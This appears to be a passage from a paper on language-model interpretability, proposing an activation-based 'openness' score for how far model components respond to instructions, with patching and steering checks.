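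Researchers could measure this by changing one thing at a time. They would choose a component and decide what counts as its own problem. Then they would record how far its activations move when the problem changes (D₁), when a relevant instruction comes before the same problem (D₂), and when an irrelevant sentence of the same length comes before it (D₃). The irrelevant sentence is necessary because any extra text will shift the activations somewhat. One simple measure would be

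openness = (D₂ − D₃) / D₁

Suppose the problem is whether a stone will sink in a lake. Replacing the stone with a cork moves the activations of the neurons for physical reasoning by 10 units. An instruction to assume that stones float moves them by 3, and an irrelevant sentence moves them by 1. Subtracting the irrelevant sentence's effect from the instruction's and dividing by the cork's gives the neurons' openness to the instruction, (3 − 1) / 10, or 0.2. If the neurons still respond to the cork, a value near zero would suggest that the instruction hardly affects them.

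A distance doesn't show whether the change is related to the instruction's meaning. Researchers could test this with Ok and Lee's method of copying activations between runs, by inserting the neurons' activations from the run with the instruction into a run without it. If the answer changed from "sink" to "float", the neurons had encoded the instruction's meaning. If it didn't, another part of the model may have changed the answer in the run with the instruction.

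A low score could also mean either that the neurons cannot receive the instruction or that they receive it and give it little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Richard Samuels, similarly notes that a mental system can have access to a whole database without consulting all of it. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by rewording the instruction, repeating it, or using steering to strengthen its trace in the activations that the neurons read. If any of these changed the neurons' output in the right direction, the neurons already had access to the instruction. Only the causal mask and a text-blind encoder guarantee a score of exactly zero.

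A part of the model that gives instructions very little weight may be effectively closed for the purpose of predicting whether a habit will survive an instruction. But to avoid the circularity that threatened Majeed's proposal about degrees of impenetrability, researchers would have to measure openness on one set of prompts and use it to predict which habits will persist on another. They would also have to compare that prediction with a simpler one based on how strongly the model favours each habitual answer when given no instruction.
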